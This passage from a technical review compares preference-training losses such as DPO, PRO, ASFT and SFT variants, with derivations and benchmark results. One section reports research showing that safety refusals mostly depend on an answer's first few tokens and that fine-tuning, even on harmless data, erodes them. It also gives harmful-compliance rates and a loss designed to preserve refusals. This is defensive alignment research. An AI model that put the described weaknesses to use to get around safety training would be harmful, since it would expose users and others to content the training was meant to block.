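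Some other settings beat DPO, 7 of 16 for Llama and 3 of 16 for Qwen, with best scores of 6.74 and 7.04 respectively. Comparing the best of 16 DPO-Shift runs with a single DPO run favours DPO-Shift, especially on a benchmark that separates similar models poorly. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when f was near 1, but the judge was shown the chosen answer and graded partly on similarity to it, and DPO-Shift is designed to make that answer more probable.

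### PRO: splitting the DPO loss in two

Guo and colleagues trace DPO's lack of control over absolute likelihood to one part of its loss. Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), starts from an identity of the sigmoid, log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d. With d = r_w − r_l, this splits the DPO loss for one pair:

```
−log σ(d) = −d/2 − ½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]
          = −½ r_w + ½ r_l + R(d)

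R(d) = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]
```

The first two terms express the preference by rewarding a higher score for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer, with a constant gradient for each score. R(d) acts as a regulariser, restraining training by penalising values of d away from 0. It stays the same if the two answers are swapped, so computing it requires no preference label. Apart from a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d).

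Guo and colleagues prove the general version for any number of answers. In this version, each answer has a preference score s, which is its average probability of beating another answer, minus one half. The score turns comparisons into a signal about individual answers. Such a signal could also come from labelling each answer good or bad, or from numerical ratings.

In the theoretical form of the loss, the regulariser covers every pair of possible answers, including unlabelled ones. If the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, their scores fall relative to the others, and those comparisons increase the regulariser. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only for the labelled pair, where an equal fall in both scores cancels out. The fall also cancels out in the preference terms, because their weights of −½ and ½ add up to zero. Restricting the regulariser to labelled answers therefore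 removes the only part of the loss that could control the absolute level of their scores.

Since the regulariser needs no labels, it can include other answers at no cost in annotation. Summing over all possible answers is impossible, and sampling some of them during training is slow. Guo and colleagues instead combine every unlabelled answer into a single "hyper response" H, whose probability is whatever the labelled answers leave over:

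```
r_H = β · log { [1 − π_θ(y_w|x) − π_θ(y_l|x)]
              / [1 − π_ref(y_w|x) − π_ref(y_l|x)] }
```

This uses only probabilities that DPO already computes. The pairwise loss, PRO-P, adds a comparison between each labelled answer and H, with neither side preferred:

```
L_PRO-P = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + R(r_w − r_H) + R(r_l − r_H)
```

Their appendix prints this formula without its leading minus sign, which a programmer copying it would have to restore.

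For answers of realistic length, π_θ(y_w|x) and π_θ(y_l|x) are so small that the hyper response H has a probability of almost 1 under both models. Its score is therefore almost zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their reported experiments. The loss they used is DPO plus two penalties that pull r_w and r_l towards zero. H is the theoretical reason for these penalties, but the program does not need to compute it.

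The penalties give both answers a finite target. By symmetry, the best scores are r_w = t and r_l = −t, and setting the derivative to zero gives

```
σ(−2t) = σ(t) − ½
t ≈ 0.76
```

With β = 0.1, the target probability for the chosen answer is about 1,900 times its probability under the reference model. When both log-probabilities fall by 50, the PRO-P loss rises from 1.91 to 5.53.

For single answers with good or bad labels, the binary version, PRO-B, uses

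```
L_PRO-B = −s · r + α · R(r)
```

where s is ½ for a good answer and −½ for a bad one, assuming the two labels have equal total weight. The minimum lies where σ(r) = ½ + s/α, which is a finite score only if α is above 1. With the default α of 2.5, σ(r) is 0.7 for a good answer, so its target is 0.85.

### How PRO performed

Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with each method at five values of β. The table gives the best results. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required length or format.

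| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO-P (pairs) | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO-B (good or bad labels) | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1 |

DPO beat KTO and NCA on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed them on the other two benchmarks. PRO beat all three, though it was only slightly ahead of NCA on MT-Bench. PRO-P and PRO-B had similar results, which suggests that treating the pairs as separate examples does little harm to performance with this form of regularisation.

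A second experiment trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1. DPO's answers grew much longer during training while its win rate fell sharply, a sign that the model was exploiting the loss instead of improving. KTO's average answer also grew, from 114 to 236 tokens, and its win rate dropped by 6.6 points. Under PRO, answer length and win rate stayed roughly constant. Guo and colleagues suspect that KTO's flat sigmoid caused its decline, because training on some examples can make other good answers so improbable that the gradient is too weak when training reaches them. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found the flat sigmoid beneficial on GSM8K, so its value seems to depend on the task and the data.

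To test extreme imbalance, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good answers in HH-RLHF, leaving about one for every 100 bad ones. They increased the weight of the remaining good answers to compensate. At first both methods failed. PRO-B won 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers and KTO won 22.6%, and both models repeated meaningless tokens. Increasing β by factors of 10 and 100 did not solve the problem, but increasing α did:

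| α | PRO-B win rate with 1% of the good answers |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 35.2% |
| 17.5 | 57.2% |
| 25 | 52.0% |

The best result exceeded the 53.4% that PRO-B reached with all the data. α matters more than β because multiplying β scales the preference term's constant push and the regulariser's maximum pull by the same amount, leaving the ratio between them, α, unchanged. With α at 2.5, the regulariser can pull back at most 2.5 times as hard as the preference term pushes, which was apparently too weak for such unbalanced data. KTO has no equivalent setting, so the experiment is better evidence that an extra control helps than that PRO is generally superior at equal tuning.

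The reverse imbalance was much easier. With 99% of the bad answers gone, PRO-B won 48.9% and KTO 48.3% without any change to α.

PRO and NCA scored closer together with numerical ratings. With two UltraFeedback answers per prompt, PRO scored 45.9 and NCA 43.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, PRO scored 30.8 and NCA 31.7. With all four answers, PRO rose to 49.5 on TruthfulQA and 32.8 on GPQA, while NCA rose to 45.8 and 32.1, so both methods could learn from the additional, mostly worse answers.

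### The methods side by side

The table expresses all targets as values of r to make them comparable, so Cal-DPO's log-ratio targets of ±1/(2β) become ±0.5. The losses of ASFT, NCA and APO-Zero consist of separate terms, so one could compute them on unpaired answers, but their papers define them for pairs, and NCA's also for sets of rated answers.

| Method | Needs pairs? | Needs a reference model? | Finite target for the chosen or good answer | Finite target for the rejected or bad answer |
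|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| ASFT | Designed for pairs | No | None | None |
| KTO | No | Yes, though a weaker variant omits it | None | None |
| NCA | Pairs or ratings | Yes | log 2 ≈ 0.69 (pairs) | None (pairs) |
| APO-Zero | Designed for pairs | Yes | None | None |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| DPO-Shift | Yes | Yes | None | None |
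| PRO | No: pairs, labels or ratings | Yes | 0.76 (pairs) | −0.76 (pairs) |

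## Can a model be aligned from good answers alone?

DPO, ASFT and the alternatives described so far all train on rejected or badly rated answers. Ordinary SFT on only the chosen answers is simpler. ASFT with λ = 0.1 is already close to this, because its penalty on the rejected answer is weak.

In the experiments below, SFT alone achieved most of DPO's gain when the chosen answers were much better than the model's own, and almost none of it when they were mediocre. Refusing harmful requests is a further problem for both SFT and DPO.

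### What SFT does to rejected answers

Hong and colleagues found that training the small model OPT-350M with SFT on the chosen replies alone also made the rejected replies more probable. They point out that the SFT loss contains only the probability of the correct token, so it does not penalise rejected replies. This explains why the loss does not stop the rise, but not what causes it. At any one position, raising the correct token's probability must lower the total for all the others, because the softmax probabilities sum to one.

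The cause is that both answers depend on the same parameters. With g_w and g_l again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small SFT step of size η on the chosen answer changes them by approximately

```
chosen:    η · ‖g_w‖²
rejected:  η · ⟨g_w, g_l⟩
```

With the invented values from earlier (‖g_w‖² = 4 and an inner product of 5), the chosen answer rises by 4η and the rejected one by 5η. The inner product is usually positive, as Yang and colleagues found on UltraFeedback, because both answers respond to the same prompt in the same language, often in similar words.

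A rise in the probabilities of both good and bad replies is not necessarily harmful, because learning the format of a dialogue raises both. The OPT-350M experiment measured these probabilities, not the quality of the text the model generates.

### How much the rejected answers contribute

Pan and colleagues argue that even in DPO, the chosen answers matter most. Their formula for DPO's optimum multiplies an answer's reference probability by (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), where π_w and π_l are the answer's frequencies among chosen and rejected answers. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β = 1, the reference probabilities cancel and the optimum is π_w, the same target as SFT on the chosen answers. With the more usual β = 0.1, the target is much more extreme, because the reference probability of an answer twice as common among chosen as among rejected answers is multiplied by 2¹⁰, or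 1,024.

The formula also suggests why it may hardly matter how bad the rejected answers are. Where chosen answers are very rare, the ratio is close to zero whether the rejected answers there are poor or terrible.

The experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT. Each UltraFeedback prompt had five answers, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. The Llama model was then trained with DPO on different combinations of these answers. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-controlled win rate.

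| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Changing the chosen answers moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected answers moved it by 2.9. The chosen answers had the larger effect even though their average reward score varied less, ranging over 4.0 points compared with 5.3 for the rejected answers. The pattern is weaker on the other benchmarks. The TruthfulQA score fell by 3.6 points when "low" answers replaced "worst" ones as the rejected answers, and accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems barely depended on either choice.

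A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers helped little when the chosen answers stayed the same. In one comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the same chosen answers and nearly halved the gap by using better rejected ones, which lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.0 to 31.6. When they kept the gap about the same and used worse chosen answers, the score fell to 24.3.

One of their results suggests that the source of the rejected answers can still matter. They started from the best/low combination and brought in the model's own answer for 10% of the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than any they got by varying the quality of the rejected answers. They call the new answers rejected, but the procedure in their appendix also lets a model-written answer become the chosen one if it scores higher, so better chosen answers may account for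 part of the gain.

### When DPO turns into SFT

Under certain conditions, the rejected answers drop out of DPO almost entirely. Suppose the chosen answers stay fixed while the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. Early on, the scores are near zero, so every pair has roughly the same weight of β/2. The average gradient is then

```
−(β/2) · average of ∇log π_θ(y_w|x)  +  (β/2) · average of ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)
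```

The second average is zero. A model with only two possible answers, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, shows why. Raising the score of A increases log π(A) at a rate of 0.3 and decreases log π(B) at a rate of 0.7. If the model draws the rejected answers itself, A comes up 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average is

```
0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0
```

The same cancellation happens with any number of answers, because their probabilities always sum to one. What remains is the SFT gradient on the chosen answers. When Pan and colleagues also kept the next term of the approximation, they found a penalty for leaving the reference model:

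```
∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ L_SFT + (β/2) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]
```

The approximation holds only when β is small, and it does not apply to ordinary DPO, whose rejected answers come from a fixed dataset. Pan and colleagues compared this online version of DPO with SFT. Both used the same chosen answers, the best of the five for each UltraFeedback prompt. The last row repeats the result for ordinary DPO with the worst answers as the rejected ones.

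| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT came within two points of online DPO on every benchmark, as the theory predicts. It achieved nearly all of ordinary DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2, but only two thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA. It achieved none of the gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The rejected answers therefore contributed something that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate does not capture. The comparison is slightly uneven because SFT used twice DPO's peak learning rate.

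Even the SFT run depended on judgements about which answers were better. These judgements affected the choice of training data rather than the loss, because a reward model trained on preferences had picked the best of five answers for each prompt.

### When the chosen answers are mediocre

SFT does much worse on a dataset whose chosen answers are no better than what the model can already write. In *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight on HH-RLHF, using either SFT on the preferred replies or DPO on the preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged the models' answers against the dataset's preferred replies.

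| Model | Data | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness | 31.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmlessness | 51.4% | 61.9% |
| Moonlight | Helpfulness | 43.5% | 56.2% |
| Moonlight | Harmlessness | 60.5% | 62.5% |

On a separate measure of improvement over the starting model, SFT scored between −1.6% and 0.6%, and DPO between 4.0% and 54.1%. Both methods were baselines in a paper that promotes another method, so neither may have been tuned much, but DPO did better than SFT in all four cases.

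In one example from the paper, the question is whether the model knows the singer Adele, and the dataset's preferred reply is only that she is very popular. The SFT model answered in the same style, calling her very talented, while the DPO model added that she is a British singer-songwriter with great success. SFT imitates the chosen answer, including its weaknesses, but DPO can learn from the pair which features people prefer and may push them further than the chosen answer does.

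SFT can come out ahead when the chosen answers are better than the model's own, as it did in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' test with unrelated answers from a stronger model.

### Replacing the logarithm

SFT's loss on a token is −log p, but any function that falls as p rises would also reward a higher probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of such functions:

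```
f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α
```

As α approaches 0, the loss for each token approaches −log p. At p = 0.5, for example, it is 0.670 with α = 0.1, compared with 0.693 for −log p. With α = 1, it is 1 − p, which the paper gives as −p because the constant does not affect training. The loss for an answer is the sum of its token losses.

The derivative of f is −p^(α−1), and the gradient of p is p · ∇log p. Multiplying them gives

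```
∇f = −p^α · ∇log p
```

so each token's SFT gradient gains a factor of p^α. The derivative of log p with respect to the correct token's own score is 1 − p, which makes the upward push on that score p^α(1 − p):

| Probability of the correct token | −log p | −p (α = 1) | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10⁻²⁰ |

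The logarithmic loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With the loss −p, where p is the token's probability, the push peaks at p = 0.5, and with α = 10 it peaks at about 0.91. Li and colleagues call losses with larger α "prior-leaning" because they rely more on the model's existing predictions. Ignoring an unexpected token is sensible if it is an error or an arbitrary choice of wording, but not if it is what the model needs to learn.

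The −p loss keeps the average probability that the ASFT paper first took as its goal, but averages over tokens instead of whole answers.

Other methods use the same weighting. Li and colleagues describe Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method by Wu and colleagues, as essentially equivalent to the −p objective. Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning also uses this weighting, and readers can easily mistake its results for evidence about Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning because both methods are abbreviated ASFT.

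### Which loss works depends on the model

Li and colleagues expected −p to help when the model already knows the subject. They measured this knowledge by the average probability a model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.50 and 0.59 for medical reasoning, and at most 0.07 for puzzles in which the model must read words drawn with typed characters. The table gives average accuracy after one epoch of training, measured by exact match for the puzzles.

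| Task | Model | Before | −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

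The −p loss clearly beat −log p in mathematics, made little difference in medicine, and failed completely on the puzzles. Two further tests fit the pattern. A model specialised in programming scored 77.8 on coding tasks with −p and 74.7 with −log p. On questions in seven languages that the models knew poorly, including Yoruba and Nepali, −log p scored 4.6 points higher with Llama and 2.9 points higher with Qwen.

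Unlikely tokens seem to cause much of the trouble in mathematics. Skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 made −log p about as good as −p, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 22.7 to 38.2. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens worked better than training on all of them.

Part of the gain in mathematics may come from the sampling method. If a context has two continuations in the data, one 70% of the time and the other 30%, the best model under −log p reproduces those proportions, while the best model under −p always picks the more common one. Li and colleagues drew the mathematics answers at random from the models' full distributions, which penalises a model that keeps some probability on unusual tokens. For medicine and the puzzles, they always took the most probable token, and −p had no clear advantage in either.

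These are mostly gains in task accuracy, but one experiment comes closer to testing alignment. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 general instructions with each loss, and an AlpacaEval 2 judge compared their answers. With a correction for answer length, the −p model won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

The trend fits the idea that stronger models benefit more from −p, but the learning rate and batch size also changed with model size, so size may not be the only cause. The experiment also had no model trained on preferences, so it doesn't show whether changing the SFT loss could replace learning from rejected answers.

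### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals, which are good answers in the sense used here. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that such training mainly changes how an answer begins. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. Forcing its answers to begin with an apology and "but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, but it usually did not start one.

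Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a gradient-based explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. The SFT gradient on a token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the gradient is 0.95, but if a later word has a probability of 0.98 because the refusal is already under way, it is only 0.02. DPO multiplies all the token gradients in an answer by the same weight, so it does not change this balance, and adding rejected answers does not by itself make training affect later tokens more.

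The paper proves that the gradient at later positions becomes small for both SFT and DPO, provided the base model predicts those tokens with near certainty. Real models satisfy this condition only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, the probability two Llama models gave the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the push to raise the token's probability is still half its maximum, and the paper's bound is too loose to rule out a large gradient. The result supports the idea that training acts more on early tokens, but does not establish how much more in practice.

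The same reasoning suggests a risk in using −p for safety training. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that word is 100 times smaller with −p than with −log p. The experiments in *Beyond Log Likelihood* did not cover refusals, so this prediction is untested there.

Changing the good answers in the training data can make refusals more robust without changing the loss. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the refusal part with ordinary SFT, mixing in harmless instructions to preserve its other abilities. The harmful text served as context, and no term in the loss lowered its probability. Before this training, the model continued a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens. Afterwards the rate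 was 2.8%, while the win rate on the original AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Qi and colleagues also designed a loss that protects existing refusals when someone fine-tunes a safe model on new data. It scores each token by its log-ratio to the original model and needs no rejected answers:

```
L = −Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log [π_θ(t) / π_aligned(t)] )
```

Here π_θ(t) and π_aligned(t) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the token at position t, and β_t is a separate temperature for each position. The gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by

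```
w_t = 2 · σ( −β_t · log [π_θ(t) / π_aligned(t)] )
```

At the start the two models are identical, so w_t is 1 and training proceeds as in SFT. The weight falls as the token becomes more probable than it was under the original model, and a larger β_t makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, these values give weights of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.89. The weighting therefore limits how much training changes the first five tokens of an answer, but has little effect on later ones.

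They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in several ways and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests. The rate before fine-tuning was 1.5%.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers after SFT | Harmful answers after constrained SFT | Task score after SFT | Task score after constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
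| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Ordinary SFT weakened refusals even when the new data was harmless, and the constraint prevented most of the damage. The constraint lowered the mathematics score by 4.3 points, although it did not lower a Gemma model's score. The method can only preserve refusals that the original model already makes, because it works by keeping the opening tokens close to that model's.

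## Does ASFT produce better-aligned models than DPO?

The evidence favours DPO. In Wang and colleagues' original experiments, ASFT beat DPO by less than a point on the main benchmark. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned eight losses using the same procedure, and DPO scored higher than ASFT in all six of their settings. Neither paper measured safety, so "better-aligned" here mostly means that another language model preferred the answers.

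### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and trained it further on UltraFeedback for two epochs using ASFT (with λ = 0.1), DPO, IPO or ORPO. Arena-Hard measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to one from an early version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each graded the answers out of 10.

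| Method | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASFT | 32.5% | 8.05 | 7.05 |
| DPO | 31.8% | 8.03 | 7.08 |
| IPO | 29.6% | 7.95 | 6.95 |
| ORPO | 28.4% | 8.01 | 7.02 |
| Starting model | 21.9% | 7.92 | 6.83 |

ASFT beats DPO on Arena-Hard by 0.7 points, equivalent to three or four of the 500 prompts. Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues report Arena-Hard confidence intervals of 1.5 to 2 points either side of each score for models of the same size, so a gap of 0.7 could easily be chance.

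MT-Bench does not show a clear difference between the two methods either. DPO scored 0.03 higher with one judge, and ASFT scored 0.02 higher with the other. Wang and colleagues accept that such small differences may be random, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions, yet they describe ASFT in their abstract as "consistently outperforming existing methods".

They also highlight a 48% improvement on Arena-Hard over the starting model. This is a relative gain, as the win rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, from 21.9% to 32.5%. DPO's relative gain over the starting model was 45%.

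ASFT's leads over IPO and ORPO are larger, at 2.9 and 4.1 points, but they depend on how well each method was tuned. Wang and colleagues call tuning crucial for every method but don't report which settings they tried for methods other than ASFT. They list only one learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and a batch size of four. Gorbatovski and colleagues got DPO's best results at learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, with a batch size of 128. The top of that range was the highest rate they tried for DPO at this stage. If the original experiments ran DPO at 10⁻⁵, that rate may have worsened its results.

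The starting model also limits what we can conclude from the experiment. ASFT is meant to let developers align a model without a separate fine-tuning stage, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through one.

### Text overlap

A second experiment compared ASFT with SFT and ORPO, but not with DPO. Wang and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then used BLEU and ROUGE scores to measure how closely the models' answers matched the reference answers in Alpaca, a set of instructions. BLEU-4 counts the runs of one to four words that an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

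| Training data | Method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | SFT | 23.7 | 32.7 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| HH-RLHF | ORPO | 35.9 | 41.4 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| HH-RLHF | ASFT | 37.7 | 43.7 | 22.4 | 30.1 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT | 25.6 | 36.3 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| UltraFeedback | ORPO | 41.0 | 44.1 | 23.9 | 33.6 |
| UltraFeedback | ASFT | 42.4 | 46.6 | 25.4 | 35.0 |

ASFT beat ORPO by 1.4 to 2.5 points on every measure. But these measures are based on how many words an answer shares with the reference, so a correct answer in different words scores badly. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's reference answers, which makes similarity to them a weak sign of quality.

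Part of HH-RLHF concerns harmlessness, but this experiment did not test whether the trained models avoided harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on usefulness and gave less attention to safety and honesty.

### Cost and mathematics

ASFT took 13% less time than DPO and used 16.7% less peak memory because it needs no reference model. The memory saving is far below half because the reference model is frozen, so DPO has to store its weights but not gradients or optimiser state for it.

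ORPO avoids the reference model too, so this advantage is not specific to ASFT. A DPO implementation can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training and store them, so the reference model doesn't occupy memory during training.

Wang and colleagues also found that ASFT made more errors on mathematical reasoning, though they give no figures. They suggest this is because Llama itself is limited in mathematics and because preference training may fail to make the chosen answers more likely. The second explanation is surprising because ASFT's loss directly rewards the probability of the chosen answer.

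### Eight losses under one procedure

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the loss from that of the training recipe. For their main experiments, they took models with no instruction training and put them all through the same SFT stage of one epoch on UltraChat. They then trained each model on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with one of eight losses.

Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, ORPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO compares length-normalised probabilities without a reference model, and asks for the gap to exceed a margin γ:

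```
L_SimPO = −log σ( β · log p_w − β · log p_l − γ )
```

The other four are pointwise: ASFT, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO.

To fit ASFT and ORPO into the procedure, Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from both losses and multiplied the log-odds by a temperature β. Both changes improved ASFT, so the comparison uses a stronger version of it than the original.

For each loss, they tried at least six values of β, in most cases with four learning rates. On the Llama models with UltraFeedback, ASFT had 24 combinations. DPO had 18 because its results worsened as the learning rate fell, so they skipped the lowest one. SimPO had only seven at 8 billion parameters, where they used one learning rate. Less tuning than DPO or SimPO therefore does not explain why ASFT lost. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days.

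### Results at 8 billion parameters

The table shows the best result for each loss on Llama 3.1 8B. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model graded the MT-Bench answers.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.3% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 4.14 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 24.4% | 19.1% | 5.22 |
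| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 5.31 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 28.6% | 20.9% | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 19.0% | 17.3% | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 18.7% | 15.1% | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% | 4.96 |

ASFT doubled the SFT model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2, but it ranked last of the eight losses on all four measures. Its length-controlled score was 6.0 points below DPO's. Each of these two scores has a margin of uncertainty of about 0.8 points, which does not include variation between training runs.

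NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO, which are also pointwise losses, all scored about 23.2%, so they share about 3.6 points of ASFT's 6.0-point deficit. ASFT scored another 2.4 points lower. Scoring the answers separately therefore seems to account for much of ASFT's deficit, but not all.

ASFT is most directly comparable to ORPO. Both use log-odds without a reference model, and neither has an SFT term in this procedure. Unlike ASFT, ORPO compares the two answers, and it scored 7.4 points higher on both length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. ORPO also did about as well as DPO, so the use of log-odds does not seem to explain ASFT's lower scores.

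A lucky setting can inflate a method's best result, especially when researchers choose settings by benchmark score. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also averaged the three best runs for each loss. DPO averaged 26.2% and ASFT 20.3%, almost the same gap as between their best runs. Every pairwise loss still averaged higher than every pointwise loss. ORPO averaged 25.7%, below DPO, so its small lead in best runs depends on finding the right setting.

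Pairwise losses might also have scored higher simply because they changed the model more. To examine this, Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted each run's length-controlled score against the trained model's KL divergence from a reference model. At this size, the pairwise losses reached higher scores for a given divergence.

GPT-4's preferences are another possible explanation, because GPT-4 labelled the training data and a related model judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But Kimi K2.5, which comes from a different developer, also graded every pairwise method above every pointwise one. On MT-Bench, only 0.06 separated the lowest pairwise score from the highest pointwise score.

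### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two papers' Arena-Hard scores are not directly comparable, because one started from Meta's instruction-trained model and the other from a model with only a basic SFT stage. The gains over each starting model are more informative:

| Method | Gain in the original experiments | Gain in the controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ASFT | 10.6 points | 10.9 points |
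| DPO | 9.9 points | 16.4 points |
| IPO | 7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| ORPO | 6.5 points | 18.3 points |

ASFT gained almost the same amount in the original experiments and the controlled comparison, while the other three methods gained far more in the latter. Good settings for ASFT and poor ones for its competitors in the original experiments would produce this pattern. The temperature, β, may have mattered as well as the learning rate. Wang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range of β for DPO, but the best value for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003.

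The starting models may also explain part of the pattern. A model that wins 2.6% of comparisons has more room to improve than one that wins 21.9%, and Meta's training may already have taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct much of what UltraFeedback contains. Rerunning the original experiment with tuned baselines would distinguish between these explanations.

### A smaller model, another family and an easier task

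The differences shrank on Llama 3.2 3B, which went through the same two training stages. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 10.3% to 11.4%, with DPO first and ASFT fourth at 10.6%, just ahead of SimPO. ASFT was further behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, with 9.2% against 11.8%. On Arena-Hard, ASFT scored 5.1% and DPO 6.8%, with confidence intervals of about one point either side.

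The results for Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer, resembled those for the larger Llama model. Every pairwise loss again did better than every pointwise one.

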